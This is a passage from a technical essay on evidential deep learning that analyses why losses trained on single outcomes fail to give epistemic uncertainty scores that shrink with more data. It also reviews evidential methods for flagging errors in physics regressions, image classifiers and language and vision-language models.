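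In the second test, only a few events very close to 200 GeV are strongly affected at low settings, and they may all fall in the training data or all in the validation data. The validation loss can then rise for a while even though the network is not overfitting, so the team advises against early stopping in this case.

### The split follows the tails

The results for added noise concern the aleatoric score. With the tie, the epistemic share of the total variance, 1/(1 + ν), becomes

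r/(r + 2α).

The data affect this share only through 2α, the degrees of freedom of the predictive distribution, which describe how heavy its tails are. The table shows the formula's results for a delay at the railway crossing with a total variance of 5.

| Degrees of freedom | 90% interval (minutes) | Epistemic variance, r = ½ | Epistemic variance, r = 1 | Epistemic variance, r = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
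| 6 | ± 3.55 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 2.50 |
| 13 | ± 3.64 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| 130 | ± 3.68 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

This may explain why the tied network measured added noise so well. The noise was normal, which favours a large α, so the tie correctly attributes almost all the variance to aleatoric uncertainty. The evidence penalty has the opposite effect because it lowers ν where targets are noisy.

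In the last two rows, the 90% intervals differ by only about two seconds, but at r = 1 the epistemic variance differs almost tenfold. The tie gives the loss a single best solution, but the loss is nearly flat around that solution when the errors are close to normal. Small random differences in training could therefore change the epistemic score a lot.

Meinert and Lavin were aware of this difficulty. The degrees of freedom of a Student-t distribution mainly affect its tails, where there are few data, and a distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and a suitably different width can closely match the centre of one with 2. In 200 fits at each of several sample sizes, they found that the estimated degrees of freedom and width were biased for small samples. They acknowledge that fixing one output in terms of another does not solve this.

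In their experiment with two targets, they kept the degrees of freedom between 3 and 13, because a Student-t distribution with more than 13 is almost indistinguishable from a normal distribution. With r = 1, this confined the epistemic variance to between 1/13 and 1/3 of the aleatoric variance, regardless of the amount of data.

Sparse data can produce heavy tails, and in that experiment the degrees of freedom fell where the points were sparse. Meinert and Lavin suggest that a more flexible distribution fits a sparse sample better even when the noise is normal. But tails can also be heavy for other reasons. If a train occasionally breaks down on the crossing, the delays have heavy tails, however many are recorded. The tied network would still assign part of this variance to epistemic uncertainty.

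In *How to Trust Learned Loop Amplitudes*, Bahl, Braun and colleagues (2026) also train networks with a Student-t likelihood, but they let the degrees of freedom vary freely and use them only to describe the shape of the systematic error. Henning Bahl and Tilman Plehn worked on both this paper and the one that tested the tie. In a simple experiment, networks learned from 100,000 examples to sum one to five random numbers. With more inputs, the errors came closer to a normal distribution, because the total error is a sum of more separate errors. The Student-t improved calibration mainly when there were few inputs. A tied network would therefore probably assign the largest epistemic share to the problem with one input, although that is where the examples cover the input space most densely.

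The choice of r is also hard to justify from data, because every value allows the same Student-t distributions and so the same likelihood. An engineer could change r after training and recalculate ν and β so that the predictions stay the same. But the change can alter how inputs rank by epistemic variance, as well as rescaling the values. For example, two inputs with total variances of 5 and 8, and with 4 and 10 degrees of freedom respectively, have epistemic variances of 1.0 and 0.7 at r = 1, so a monitor would rank the first as more uncertain. At r = 10 the epistemic variances are 3.6 and 4.0, and the order reverses.

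The tie also prevents a network from predicting almost no evidence. Since α is always above 1, ν is always above 2 when r = 1, and the epistemic share stays below a third on every input, however unfamiliar. The epistemic variance can still become very large as α approaches 1, but the aleatoric variance grows with it.

### A region without data

*Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* tested epistemic uncertainty by removing every event within 40 GeV of 200 GeV from the training and validation sets but keeping such events in the test set. Epistemic uncertainty rose inside this gap for both the ensemble and the Bayesian network. Outside the gap, the ensemble's returned to normal, but the Bayesian network's stayed high. Aleatoric uncertainty also rose inside the gap for both methods, so neither cleanly separated the two kinds of uncertainty.

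With evidential regression, both uncertainties stayed flat across the gap. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists evidential regression among the methods that identify "numerical noise or gaps in the training data". In a public report from November 2025 on the submitted paper, an anonymous referee asked mostly about the bias of the ensembles and requested no changes to the evidential results.

The flat score did little harm in this case. The amplitude hardly varies in the gap, so the predictions there were still good. The team expects much worse predictions in gaps where the amplitude varies more, and a monitor could miss them if the score stayed flat there too.

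The tie does not push the network to raise its uncertainty in the gap. The loss acts only on training examples, so the network fills in α from the examples on either side. If the errors have similar tails on both sides, α will probably stay about the same in between. Meinert and Lavin had made a related point about the cubic curve, writing that a network cannot identify rising epistemic uncertainty outside the training range. They designed their own data to become sparse instead of stopping altogether.

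Epistemic uncertainty should also fall as the training data grow. The team varied the training set size from about 13,000 to 880,000 events, but only for the ensembles, whose uncertainties stabilized once they had around 10% of the data. The paper has no such test for the tied network, so that network's small epistemic uncertainty on clean data could be due to either plentiful data or errors close to normal.

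One alternative is to keep the tie between the two outputs but get the evidence from a source other than the tails. The density-based gene-response network of Cheng and colleagues does this, with a ratio equivalent to r = ½. Its evidence should be lower for inputs that fall in a gap in the training data, if its internal representation keeps those inputs apart from the training examples.

A monitor that needs only reliable intervals can avoid the split. Dubey and colleagues use conformal prediction, which sets aside a calibration set, measures how large the errors are relative to the stated uncertainty, and rescales the intervals to cover the required share of errors. This guarantees the required coverage on average for new inputs from the same distribution, whatever the shape of the error distribution. But intervals can still be too wide in easy regions and too narrow in hard ones. Standard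 versions of the method had this problem on LHC amplitudes, so Dubey and colleagues added a correction that varies between regions. This correction also has to be estimated from data, and a calibration set with the same gap as the training set would contain no errors from inside that gap.

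## What unlimited data shows about the training loss

We can test an epistemic score by removing data from a region, as the physicists did around 200 GeV, or by adding data. If the score reflects what the model has not learned, it should fall towards zero on familiar inputs as the training set grows without limit. Its size should also be right at each stage of that growth. After a thousand examples, for instance, it should match how much those examples leave uncertain.

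An evidential network is usually trained on one recorded outcome per input, and its loss compares the outputs with that outcome. Several researchers have asked whether minimising such a loss can produce a score with these properties. Their answers are mostly negative, and the simple example of a biased coin shows why.

### How much a fitted coin would vary

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, and an ordinary model estimates this probability by the share of heads in N training tosses. The estimate varies from one set of N tosses to another, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/N). This is 0.145 for 10 tosses, 0.046 for 100 and 0.005 for 10,000.

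Jürgens and colleagues judge evidential networks against this kind of variation, as in their resampling test on the cubic curve. For each input, their reference distribution is the distribution of an ordinary network's predictions over fresh training sets of size N. An evidential network trained once on N examples should output a second-order distribution close to the reference. The reference depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimiser, so they don't claim that it is the true epistemic uncertainty. It can also be too narrow, because the predictions of a network that makes the same mistake on every training set would vary little.

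With two classes, the Dirichlet distribution reduces to the Beta distribution. Beta(7, 3), which has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.138, would be a good output after about 10 tosses. Beta(70, 30), which has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.046, would be a good output after about 100. A loss that measured epistemic uncertainty would lead the network to output the wider distribution after 10 tosses and the narrower one after 100.

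### Scoring the average and averaging the scores

The marginal likelihood loss averages the second-order distribution into a single prediction, then scores it. Both Beta distributions predict heads with probability 0.7, so both have an expected loss of −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3 = 0.611, and no number of tosses can distinguish them. Meinert and colleagues found the same ambiguity in the regression outputs ν and β.

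The alternative is to score every possible heads probability and then average the scores over the second-order distribution. For a classifier this gives the expected cross-entropy. For Beta(a, b) and this coin it equals

0.7 [ψ(a + b) − ψ(a)] + 0.3 [ψ(a + b) − ψ(b)],

where ψ is again the digamma function.

| Second-order distribution | Standard deviation | Loss on the averaged prediction | Averaged loss |
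|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(7, 3) | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.664 |
| Beta(70, 30) | 0.046 | 0.611 | 0.616 |
| All mass at 0.7 | 0 | 0.611 | 0.611 |

The averaged loss does separate the distributions, but it is always lower for the narrower one. The logarithmic loss is convex, so guesses scattered around 0.7 have a higher average loss than 0.7 itself. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of tosses, so expressing certainty reduces the loss as much for a network trained on seven heads in ten tosses as for one trained on seven million in ten million.

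Jürgens and colleagues prove that, for classification, regression and counts, a network minimises the averaged loss when it puts all its mass on a single fitted prediction at every training input. They assume that the underlying loss is convex in the predicted distribution and that the network can represent any second-order distribution.

For counts, such as the number of trains in an hour, the usual model puts a gamma distribution over the rate of a Poisson distribution. Each averaged prediction corresponds to exactly one gamma distribution, so the loss on the averaged prediction completely determines the network's outputs. But those outputs describe the curve that best fits the distribution of the counts, not the network's uncertainty about the rate. The tied regression network had a similar weakness, because the epistemic share of its uncertainty depended on the tails of the errors.

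Their simulation shows the pull towards certainty. They trained small networks on 100, 500 or 1,000 labelled points, where the probability of a positive label rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and falls back again. At the sample sizes they plotted, networks trained with the averaged loss and no regulariser gave a very narrow band around the prediction, much narrower than the reference. The two Beta parameters were still growing after 15,000 epochs.

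### How the regulariser sets the spread

Most methods that use the averaged loss prevent this collapse by adding λ times the KL divergence from a flat distribution. For the coin, we can calculate exactly what the network learns with this added term.

Let q be the network's distribution over the heads probability θ. If a toss comes up heads, the loss is the average of −log θ under q plus λ KL(q ‖ flat). Dividing by λ turns this into the KL divergence between q and a distribution proportional to θ^(1/λ), up to a constant. That distribution is Beta(1 + 1/λ, 1), which is what a Bayesian with a flat prior would believe after seeing 1/λ heads. A single toss therefore counts as 1/λ tosses. Training averages this loss over all the tosses, of which 70% are heads, and the best output is

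Beta(1 + 0.7/λ, 1 + 0.3/λ).

The table compares its standard deviation with the variation over fresh samples, assuming that exactly 70% of the training tosses came up heads.

| Tosses | Variation over fresh samples | Network, λ = 0.1 | Network, λ = 0.01 | Network, λ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.145 | 0.131 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.131 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.045 | 0.005 |

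A Bayesian update sums over the tosses, while the training loss averages over them, so the number of tosses cancels out of the loss. Setting λ = 1/N, where N is the number of tosses, would give the right answer for this coin. But a network uses a single λ for all its inputs. If its training data contain ten tosses of one coin and ten thousand of another, the first coin needs λ = 0.1 and the second needs λ = 0.0001.

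Maohao Shen and colleagues prove the general theorem in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* They show that reverse-KL prior networks, belief matching (which uses the loss just worked through) and posterior networks all have the same loss, under different names and justifications. Minimising it fits the network to a fixed target. For class probabilities η and a flat prior, the target is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 1 + η/λ. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a network that can represent any function, and an optimiser that finds the global minimum.

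Shen and colleagues' theorem also covers a closely related version of Sensoy and colleagues' squared-error loss, for which the fixed target has no simple formula. This version penalizes the divergence of the whole Dirichlet distribution from a flat one, whereas Sensoy and colleagues exempt evidence for the correct class from the penalty.

To test the prediction, Shen and colleagues trained evidential classifiers on sets of photographs of different sizes. They measured epistemic uncertainty by mutual information, which is how much knowing the true class probabilities would reduce the entropy of the label. Test accuracy rose with more data, while the average mutual information stayed almost constant.

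The aleatoric estimate also changed with λ, although label noise should not depend on a training setting. The formula for the coin shows the same effect. The expected entropy of a toss under the network's distribution is 0.54 at λ = 1, 0.60 at λ = 0.1 and 0.61 at λ = 0.01, and the true value is 0.61.

This analysis sharpens an earlier one in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), where Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman required that uncertainty fall steadily as the sample grows and that the second-order distribution shrink to a single point in the limit. According to Shen and colleagues, the 2022 paper argued that classifiers trained with the averaged loss violate the first requirement when λ is zero or too small and the second when it is too large. They consider two of the three proofs wrong because the proofs take the entropy of a distribution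 concentrated on a point to be 0 instead of minus infinity. They say that once this is corrected, the claim about small positive values of λ fails. The other two claims still hold, and the one about large λ becomes stronger, because the distribution does not shrink to a point for any positive λ.

Jürgens and colleagues reach a weaker conclusion about regularised losses by a different route. They show that adding the regulariser is equivalent to capping the network's total certainty over the training examples, with λ setting the cap. They also prove that for any data there is some λ and some input for which the output differs from the reference. This doesn't rule out that some other λ works.

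The result also covers the loss on the averaged prediction, where the regulariser has even more influence. All distributions with a mean of 0.7 fit the data equally well, so a very weak regulariser selects the flattest of them. For the coin, this is roughly Beta(2.0, 0.8), whether the network was trained on a hundred tosses or a million.

### One outcome per input

In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), Bengs and colleagues addressed whether a better regulariser or a different loss might solve the problem. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can expect the best score by reporting what they believe. The logarithmic loss is proper for ordinary predictions, since someone who believes that a coin has a 0.7 chance of heads does best by saying 0.7. According to both Shen and colleagues and Jürgens and colleagues, the 2023 paper extends the definition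 to second-order distributions and argues that practically no loss of the usual form is proper for them.

Suppose one bag holds coins whose heads probabilities follow Beta(7, 3), and another holds coins whose probabilities follow Beta(70, 30). If we draw a coin, toss it once and put it back, heads comes up 70% of the time with either bag. Any loss computed from the network's output and that one toss therefore has the same expected value for both bags, so the same output minimises it. The same argument applies to a language model that trains on one next word for each context.

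Tossing the same coin twice would help distinguish the bags, because both tosses would come up heads 50.9% of the time with the first bag and 49.2% with the second. But most training sets don't contain repeated outcomes for the same input.

Shen and colleagues think this impossibility result has limited reach, because evidential methods minimise a KL divergence to a target distribution rather than a loss of the form analysed in the 2023 paper. This is a good reply for methods that train on the predictions of several networks, where the target contains information about the spread of those predictions. It is less convincing for standard evidential training, where the target depends only on the recorded label, so the loss is still a function of the outputs and one outcome.

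### Which results cover regression

The 2022 paper by Bengs and colleagues covers only classification, and the 2023 paper also covers regression. Jürgens and colleagues cover both, and their proof that the best outputs are not unique applies directly to the marginal likelihood loss of *Deep Evidential Regression*. Their theorem about regularisers does not apply to that paper, because it assumes a KL regulariser, whereas Amini and colleagues use the error multiplied by the evidence.

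Shen and colleagues extend their theorem to regression, but only for the averaged loss, and they state that their analysis does not include Amini and colleagues' objective. The methods it covers are a regression version of prior networks and the natural posterior network, which Charpentier and colleagues published in 2022. For the normal-inverse-gamma distribution the averaged loss is

½ [α(y − γ)²/β + 1/ν + log β − ψ(α) + log 2π].

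The term 1/ν shrinks as ν grows, so increasing the evidence about the mean always lowers this loss. In the railway crossing example, raising ν from 4 to 100 lowers the loss by 0.12 regardless of the recorded delay. With a KL regulariser and λ = 0.01, the theorem implies that ν settles at its prior value plus 100, as if every crossing had 100 recorded trains.

Amini and colleagues' objective goes wrong in the opposite direction, since its penalty keeps pulling ν towards zero however much data the network has.

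### The same aim as an energy score

If the sum S of the Dirichlet parameters isn't a count of data, its success at detecting unfamiliar images needs another explanation. Shen and colleagues compare S with the energy score from Weitang Liu and colleagues' *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020). That method adds up the exponentials of an ordinary classifier's raw outputs and defines the energy as minus the logarithm of the sum. Training pushes the energy down on familiar images and up on examples of unfamiliar ones.

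With an exponential output layer, S is almost the same sum. The evidential loss pushes S to about 1/λ on familiar images. Prior networks also train on unfamiliar examples, where their loss pushes S down to the number of classes. On this reading, the Dirichlet distribution is a convenient way to build a detector, and its parameters don't have to represent counts.

Two experiments support the comparison. Shen and colleagues replaced the evidential loss with a plain squared error between the logarithms of the network's parameters and fixed target values, and the network detected unfamiliar images about as well. They also varied λ from 0.1 down to 0.0001 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, and detection always improved as λ decreased. At λ = 0.0001, the loss sets a target of 10,000 imagined observations for every familiar photograph. An engineer who tunes λ for detection will therefore choose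 a value unrelated to the amount of data.

The energy comparison explains less about methods that never train on unfamiliar examples, because their loss specifies S only on familiar inputs. In a test with three clusters of points in a plane, belief matching failed to separate the clusters from the empty regions around them, but it did very well on photographs. The table gives the average AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 test images from each of four other sets (house numbers, clothing, a broader photograph collection and corrupted CIFAR-10 images). Differential entropy, in the last column, measures the spread of the Dirichlet distribution directly.

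| Method | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensoy and colleagues' loss | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Belief matching | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Reverse-KL prior network | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Posterior network | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Natural posterior network | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Distilled ensemble | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Distilled bootstrap | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The prior network did worse than belief matching even though it had trained on unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100. Shen and colleagues traced part of this to batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales the network's internal values, and found that removing it improved detection. The natural posterior network's low value means that mutual information usually ranked unfamiliar images as more certain than familiar ones, while differential entropy from the same network ranked them somewhat better than chance. An engineer who builds a monitor on such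 a network's "epistemic uncertainty" therefore has to check which formula the code uses.

### Evidence from density

Posterior networks, which Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann proposed in 2020, try to make evidence a real count. They estimate how densely the training examples of each class lie around an input in the network's internal features, and set

α_k = 1 + N_k × p(features | class k),

where N_k is the number of training examples in class k. Doubling the data doubles the evidence if the density stays the same. As in the gene-response network of Cheng and colleagues, evidence falls where training examples are sparse, which meets the NeurIPS reviewer's objection.

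The method doesn't fully answer the sample-size objection. The network's features are trained with the same averaged loss, which still pushes total evidence on familiar inputs toward 1/λ. The network can approach this value by packing the features more tightly or spreading them out, so that the density compensates for the number of examples. Shen and colleagues apply their theorem to posterior networks, among other methods.

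The method also depends on features that keep unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones. Shen and colleagues trained a posterior network with only two features so they could plot them. The density estimate gave high uncertainty away from the training examples, as intended, but the network had mapped the unfamiliar images onto the same region as the familiar ones. With more features this overlap may be less severe, but density becomes harder to estimate.

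### Training on the disagreement of many networks

Shen and colleagues blame the failure on training only a single network. Its weights hold no information about other sets of weights that would have fitted the data, so the second-order distribution cannot represent those other sets.

Their remedy has two stages:

1. They draw 100 random subsets, each containing 80% of the training data, and train an ordinary classifier on each.
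2. They train one evidential network to output, for every training input, a Dirichlet distribution that assigns high probability to the 100 predictions.

The second stage is called distillation, and Malinin and colleagues had already used it with ordinary ensembles. Its targets are sets of predicted probabilities instead of single labels, so the sample-size objection and the argument about single outcomes no longer apply. In Shen and colleagues' test, the distilled network's epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew.

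The score may still be the wrong size. If we take such subsets of the coin tosses, the share of heads varies only half as much between them as between fresh samples, because any two subsets have most of their tosses in common. With 100 tosses, the standard deviation would be 0.023 instead of 0.046. It falls at the right rate as the number of tosses grows, so multiplying by two would correct it for the coin. Real networks also vary with their starting weights, so the factor may differ for them.

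The distilled network needs only one run for each prediction, but it requires training 100 other networks first, and detection improved with the number of networks. Distillation also loses information far from the data, because the distilled network trains only on the 100 classifiers' predictions for familiar images. The classifiers may disagree strongly about an unfamiliar image, but the distilled network's output there is again an extrapolation. This seems to have done little harm on CIFAR-10, where the distilled bootstrap had the highest average in the table, though it led belief matching by only about 0.005. Shen and colleagues report a larger advantage for distillation when CIFAR-100 was the familiar dataset.

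### A Bayesian reading of the same loss

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, defend the mathematics of evidential classification. They start from generalised Bayesian updating, in which a temperature τ controls how much each observation counts. Observing one label adds τ to that class's parameter in a flat Dirichlet prior. They show that the evidential loss is the standard variational objective for approximating the resulting posterior, with λ = 1/τ. Evidence is then a pseudo-count that the network computes from the input.

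This addresses the complaint that evidential losses are ad hoc, and it fits several later variants into one scheme. Some variants change the strength of the prior, which is normally the number of classes. Pandey and Yu's correction for zero evidence amounts to a stronger update for the correct class. Liu and colleagues report that their configurable version performs about as well as existing methods or better.

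They also reinterpret vacuity as distributional uncertainty, meaning the spread of the class probabilities that a single fixed network outputs. They prove that for large S the mutual information is approximately (K − 1)/(2S), where K is the number of classes, so it shrinks in proportion to vacuity. They reserve "epistemic uncertainty" for uncertainty about the weights, which the method leaves out.

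The sample-size objection remains. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that evidential methods do not reduce epistemic uncertainty to zero even with unlimited data, and their derivation helps explain why. Each training example has its own target, in which one label counts as τ observations, and the network fits a compromise between these targets. Exact Bayesian updating would instead start each update from the result of the previous one, so the observations would accumulate. The Bayesian interpretation is therefore accurate for each example but not for the whole dataset.

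### Checking a score against recorded outcomes

The reference distribution is hard to use outside simulations because it requires many fresh training sets from the same source. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a check for binary classifiers that needs only ordinary labelled data. The check groups inputs for which the model outputs the same second-order distribution, then compares the share of positive labels in each group with the mean of that distribution. The model is epistemically calibrated if the two are equal for every possible output.

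Hoarau's test is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose a model predicts 0.7 for two equally large groups of inputs, with a narrow distribution for the first and a wide one for the second. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second are positive, the predictions are calibrated overall but fail the test. Such a check could help a monitor by revealing when predictions with high reported uncertainty are systematically too high or too low.

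Hoarau also states the condition in terms of variance. If we draw predictions from the model's distribution, their average squared distance from the true frequency should equal the variance the model outputs. His error measure groups similar outputs into bins and averages the difference between these two quantities.

The test constrains the size of the epistemic score less than this wording suggests. The average squared distance from the true frequency always equals the variance plus the squared gap between the mean and that frequency, so it matches the variance whenever the mean is right, however wide the distribution is. For our coin, Beta(7, 3), Beta(70, 30) and complete certainty at 0.7 would all pass, after ten tosses or ten million. A network with λ = 0.1 would fail slightly, but only because the regulariser pulls its mean down to 0.67. Epistemic calibration is therefore a practical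 check of the predictions within each level of reported uncertainty, but it can't show whether that uncertainty falls as it should with more data.

In Hoarau's experiments on a toy problem, the error of a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) fell from 0.07 with 10 training points to 0.007 with more than 50. The error also rose with the noise in the data. He then split CIFAR-10 into ten yes-or-no tasks. Dropout and a variant that randomly removes connections did well on these, while the random forest did worst among the methods whose outputs suit the test. His main comparison includes no evidential network.

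### What a ranking still requires

The critics offer the most practical defence of evidential scores. Jürgens and colleagues point out that detecting unfamiliar inputs needs only relative scores, and think this probably explains why evidential methods do well at it. They suggest the scores may behave like estimates of density in the network's features, but say this needs more research. Shen and colleagues accept evidential networks as efficient detectors but object to treating their outputs as measurements of the two kinds of uncertainty. Meinert and colleagues had defended the regression score in much the same way.

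According to this defence, the impossibility results are correct, but a monitor can work without what they rule out. This is reasonable when an engineer sets the threshold using labelled examples, since the CIFAR-10 figures show that a score can separate familiar from unfamiliar images well even if it doesn't depend on sample size.

But the theorem also limits how well S can rank familiar inputs. A perfectly trained network would have the same S on all of them, so an input with ten similar training examples would show as much evidence as one with ten thousand. Any difference in S would have to come from imperfect training, and may or may not follow the amount of data. A monitor for likely errors can partly compensate by using the total uncertainty, which includes the predicted class probabilities. A team that uses the epistemic score to decide where to collect more data has no such substitute.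 If the network is close to the optimum, new examples from a sparse region will improve its predictions there without lowering the score, so the team would keep collecting data from that region.

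## Flagging errors in language and vision-language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary of around 100,000. Each choice is a classification, so the three designs in this section use the Dirichlet distribution or a related theory of belief. The four-output regression head would better suit a reward model, which grades an answer with a number, or a probe that predicts a number from a model's internal activations, but none of the three designs was tested on either.

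Training a large model from scratch is very expensive, so all three methods start from a trained model. One computes its scores from the model without changing it, one fine-tunes the model with an evidential loss, and one adds a small network on top.

A Dirichlet distribution over the whole vocabulary would be awkward because every parameter is normally at least 1. Wang (2026), in *Decoupling Is Not Identification*, proves that the highest class probability then cannot exceed 1 − (K − 1)/S. With 100,000 tokens, a probability of 0.99 would require S to be about 10 million, however little of the training data covered the subject. With the four answer letters of a multiple-choice question, S only has to be 300. The fine-tuned and added-network designs were both evaluated on such questions.

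### Conflict and ignorance in the output layer

*Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that take an image and a question and reply in text. These models sometimes hallucinate, for example by naming an object that isn't in the image. The paper's method for detecting such errors needs no training and uses Dempster–Shafer theory, in which belief can be assigned to a set of possibilities as well as to a single one.

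The model's last layer multiplies a list of internal features by a table of weights to give each token a raw score. Huang and colleagues treat each feature as evidence for or against each token:

1. They compute an evidence weight for every pair of feature and token. A positive weight supports the token and a negative one opposes it.
2. For each token j, they add up the positive weights to get the support e⁺ⱼ, and the sizes of the negative weights to get the opposition e⁻ⱼ.
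3. They turn each sum e into a degree of belief, 1 − exp(−e), and combine the beliefs across tokens with Dempster's rule, the theory's standard formula for merging evidence.

With J tokens, the combined support for token j and the combined opposition to it are

η⁺ⱼ = (exp(e⁺ⱼ) − 1) / (Σₖ exp(e⁺ₖ) − J + 1)

η⁻ⱼ = 1 − exp(−e⁻ⱼ) / (1 − Πₖ(1 − exp(−e⁻ₖ))).

Conflict is Σⱼ η⁺ⱼη⁻ⱼ, and ignorance is Σⱼ exp(−e⁻ⱼ). The score for a whole answer is the average over its tokens.

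Suppose a model has to name the vehicle in a photograph and has only three tokens to choose from.

| Support (bus, car, lorry) | Opposition (bus, car, lorry) | Conflict | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 3 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 4, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 3 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 |

In the top row, all the evidence supports "bus". In the middle row, there is strong evidence both for and against "bus", and conflict rises. In the bottom row, there is no evidence. Ignorance is roughly the number of tokens that no evidence rules out. It does not depend on support, so raising the support for "bus" from 4 to 40 would not change it.

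The first step is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues choose the evidence weights to be as small as possible overall, so that the method assigns no more belief than the features justify. But if we substitute their printed solution into their formula, the weight between a feature and a token cancels out, leaving the feature's value times an average of many weights. The result doesn't clearly measure how much a feature supports a particular token, though their code may compute something different.

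The hallucination test used multiple-choice questions about which objects an image contains and how those objects relate. The four models answered between 46% and 73% of the questions correctly. The table gives the AUROC for ranking wrong answers above right ones.

| Score | DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B | MoF-Models-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.611 | 0.855 | 0.761 |
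| Ignorance | 0.716 | 0.591 | 0.768 | 0.553 | 0.657 |
| Entropy of token probabilities | 0.771 | 0.742 | 0.755 | 0.701 | 0.742 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.594 | 0.792 | 0.590 | 0.827 | 0.703 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.517 | 0.501 | 0.775 | 0.722 | 0.629 |
| Self-consistency | 0.660 | 0.640 | 0.696 | 0.500 | 0.624 |

HiddenDetect checks the model's internal states for signs of refusal. Self-consistency measures how often ten sampled answers agree, and semantic entropy measures how much their meanings vary.

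Conflict has the best average, but it leads plain entropy by only 0.019, and entropy takes even less computation. The two are practically equal on DeepSeek, and conflict does much worse on InternVL. Huang and colleagues conclude that hallucinations come with high conflict, while failures on unfamiliar inputs come with high ignorance. That holds for the averages, but ignorance detected hallucinations far better than conflict did on InternVL, so an engineer would have to check which score works on their model.

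Conflict had a much larger advantage for errors on manipulated or unfamiliar images, but barely beat HiddenDetect at detecting harmful answers. Across all the kinds of failure tested, including hallucinations, conflict averaged 0.812 and ignorance 0.783, against 0.707 for the best alternative. On InternVL, computing conflict added about a millisecond to the 96 milliseconds the model needed for an answer, while the methods that sample ten answers took about 0.9 seconds.

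Even on the unfamiliar images, the AUROC measures how well each score separates wrong answers from right ones, not how well it detects unfamiliar images. The results also don't show whether a threshold chosen on ordinary photographs would still work on the unfamiliar images.

Asking the models to abstain was a poor substitute for a score. When Huang and colleagues added "none of the above" to the hallucination questions and told two of the models to pick it if they were unsure, both picked it less than 5% of the time.

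### Limiting the evidence for the right answer

Fine-tuning a language model on a small dataset often makes it overconfident. Li, Rügamer and colleagues (2025) address this by fine-tuning with an evidential loss in *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning*. They compute the evidence for each possible answer with softplus, as in ordinary evidential classification.

This loss can also make a model overconfident, because Sensoy and colleagues' penalty removes evidence for wrong answers but nothing limits the evidence for the right one. If a model assigns 10 units of evidence to the correct letter of a four-option question and none to the others, the squared-error loss is 0.086 and the predicted probability of the correct letter is 0.79. With 100 units, the loss falls to 0.002 and the probability rises to 0.97. More evidence for the correct answer always lowers the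 loss on a training question, even if the model has only memorised that answer.

Li and colleagues add an information bottleneck, a term that limits how much the raw outputs can depend on the input. The last layer produces two numbers for each answer, a mean μ and a spread σ, and training draws the raw output at random from a normal distribution with those values. The added term is the KL divergence from a standard normal distribution. Up to a constant it equals

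½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 2 log σⱼ),

multiplied by a weight that they call β, which has nothing to do with the β of evidential regression. The term is smallest when every mean is 0 and every spread is 1.

How much the μ²/2 term restrains confidence depends heavily on its weight. Ten units of evidence need a raw output μ of about 10, and a hundred units need about 100, so μ²/2 grows from 50 to 5,000. With a weight of 0.0001, the extra evidence in the example would add 0.5 to the loss through this term and lower the rest of the loss by only 0.084. With a weight of 0.000002, the term would add only 0.01, so becoming more confident would still reduce the total loss.

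*Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (2026) reports that the best weight did not carry over between model sizes or datasets. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, a weight of 0.00009 gave a calibration error of 0.044 for the base model and 0.112 for its companion model. A weight of 0.0005 gave errors of 0.121 and 0.054, respectively. On the easier set, the best weight for the base model was 45 times smaller than on the harder one. These figures come from one random seed, but the differences are large. An engineer who fine-tunes a new model would have to search for the best weight again.

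Li and colleagues report that their method outperforms other evidential methods and several non-evidential ones while using less than 2% more computation than the original model. Their calibration tests assess how well the method's score indicates errors. They also tested whether the score detects unfamiliar questions, by fine-tuning the model on one set of questions and checking whether the score separated that set from others.

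### An answer option that did not exist

In published results for Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, vacuity separated other question sets from OpenBookQA with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.95. McNamara (2026), in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, got similar figures with the original code but could not reproduce them with an independent implementation.

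The difference came from the number of classes. OpenBookQA questions have four options, but the original code scored questions from the two ARC datasets of school science questions as if they had five, although 99.5% of them have four. Vacuity is K/S, so with S unchanged, counting five classes instead of four raises it by 25%. This partly explains why the unfamiliar ARC questions looked more uncertain. The token for the fifth option, "E", also contributed its own evidence, which changed S and lowered the highest predicted probability.

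McNamara rescored the same models with four classes throughout. The table shows the AUROC of vacuity in the original code.

| Unfamiliar questions | Bottleneck, five classes | Bottleneck, four classes | Standard loss, five classes | Standard loss, four classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easy | 0.961 | 0.596 | 0.855 | 0.546 |
| ARC, hard | 0.967 | 0.670 | 0.866 | 0.601 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.941 | 0.597 | 0.873 | 0.650 |
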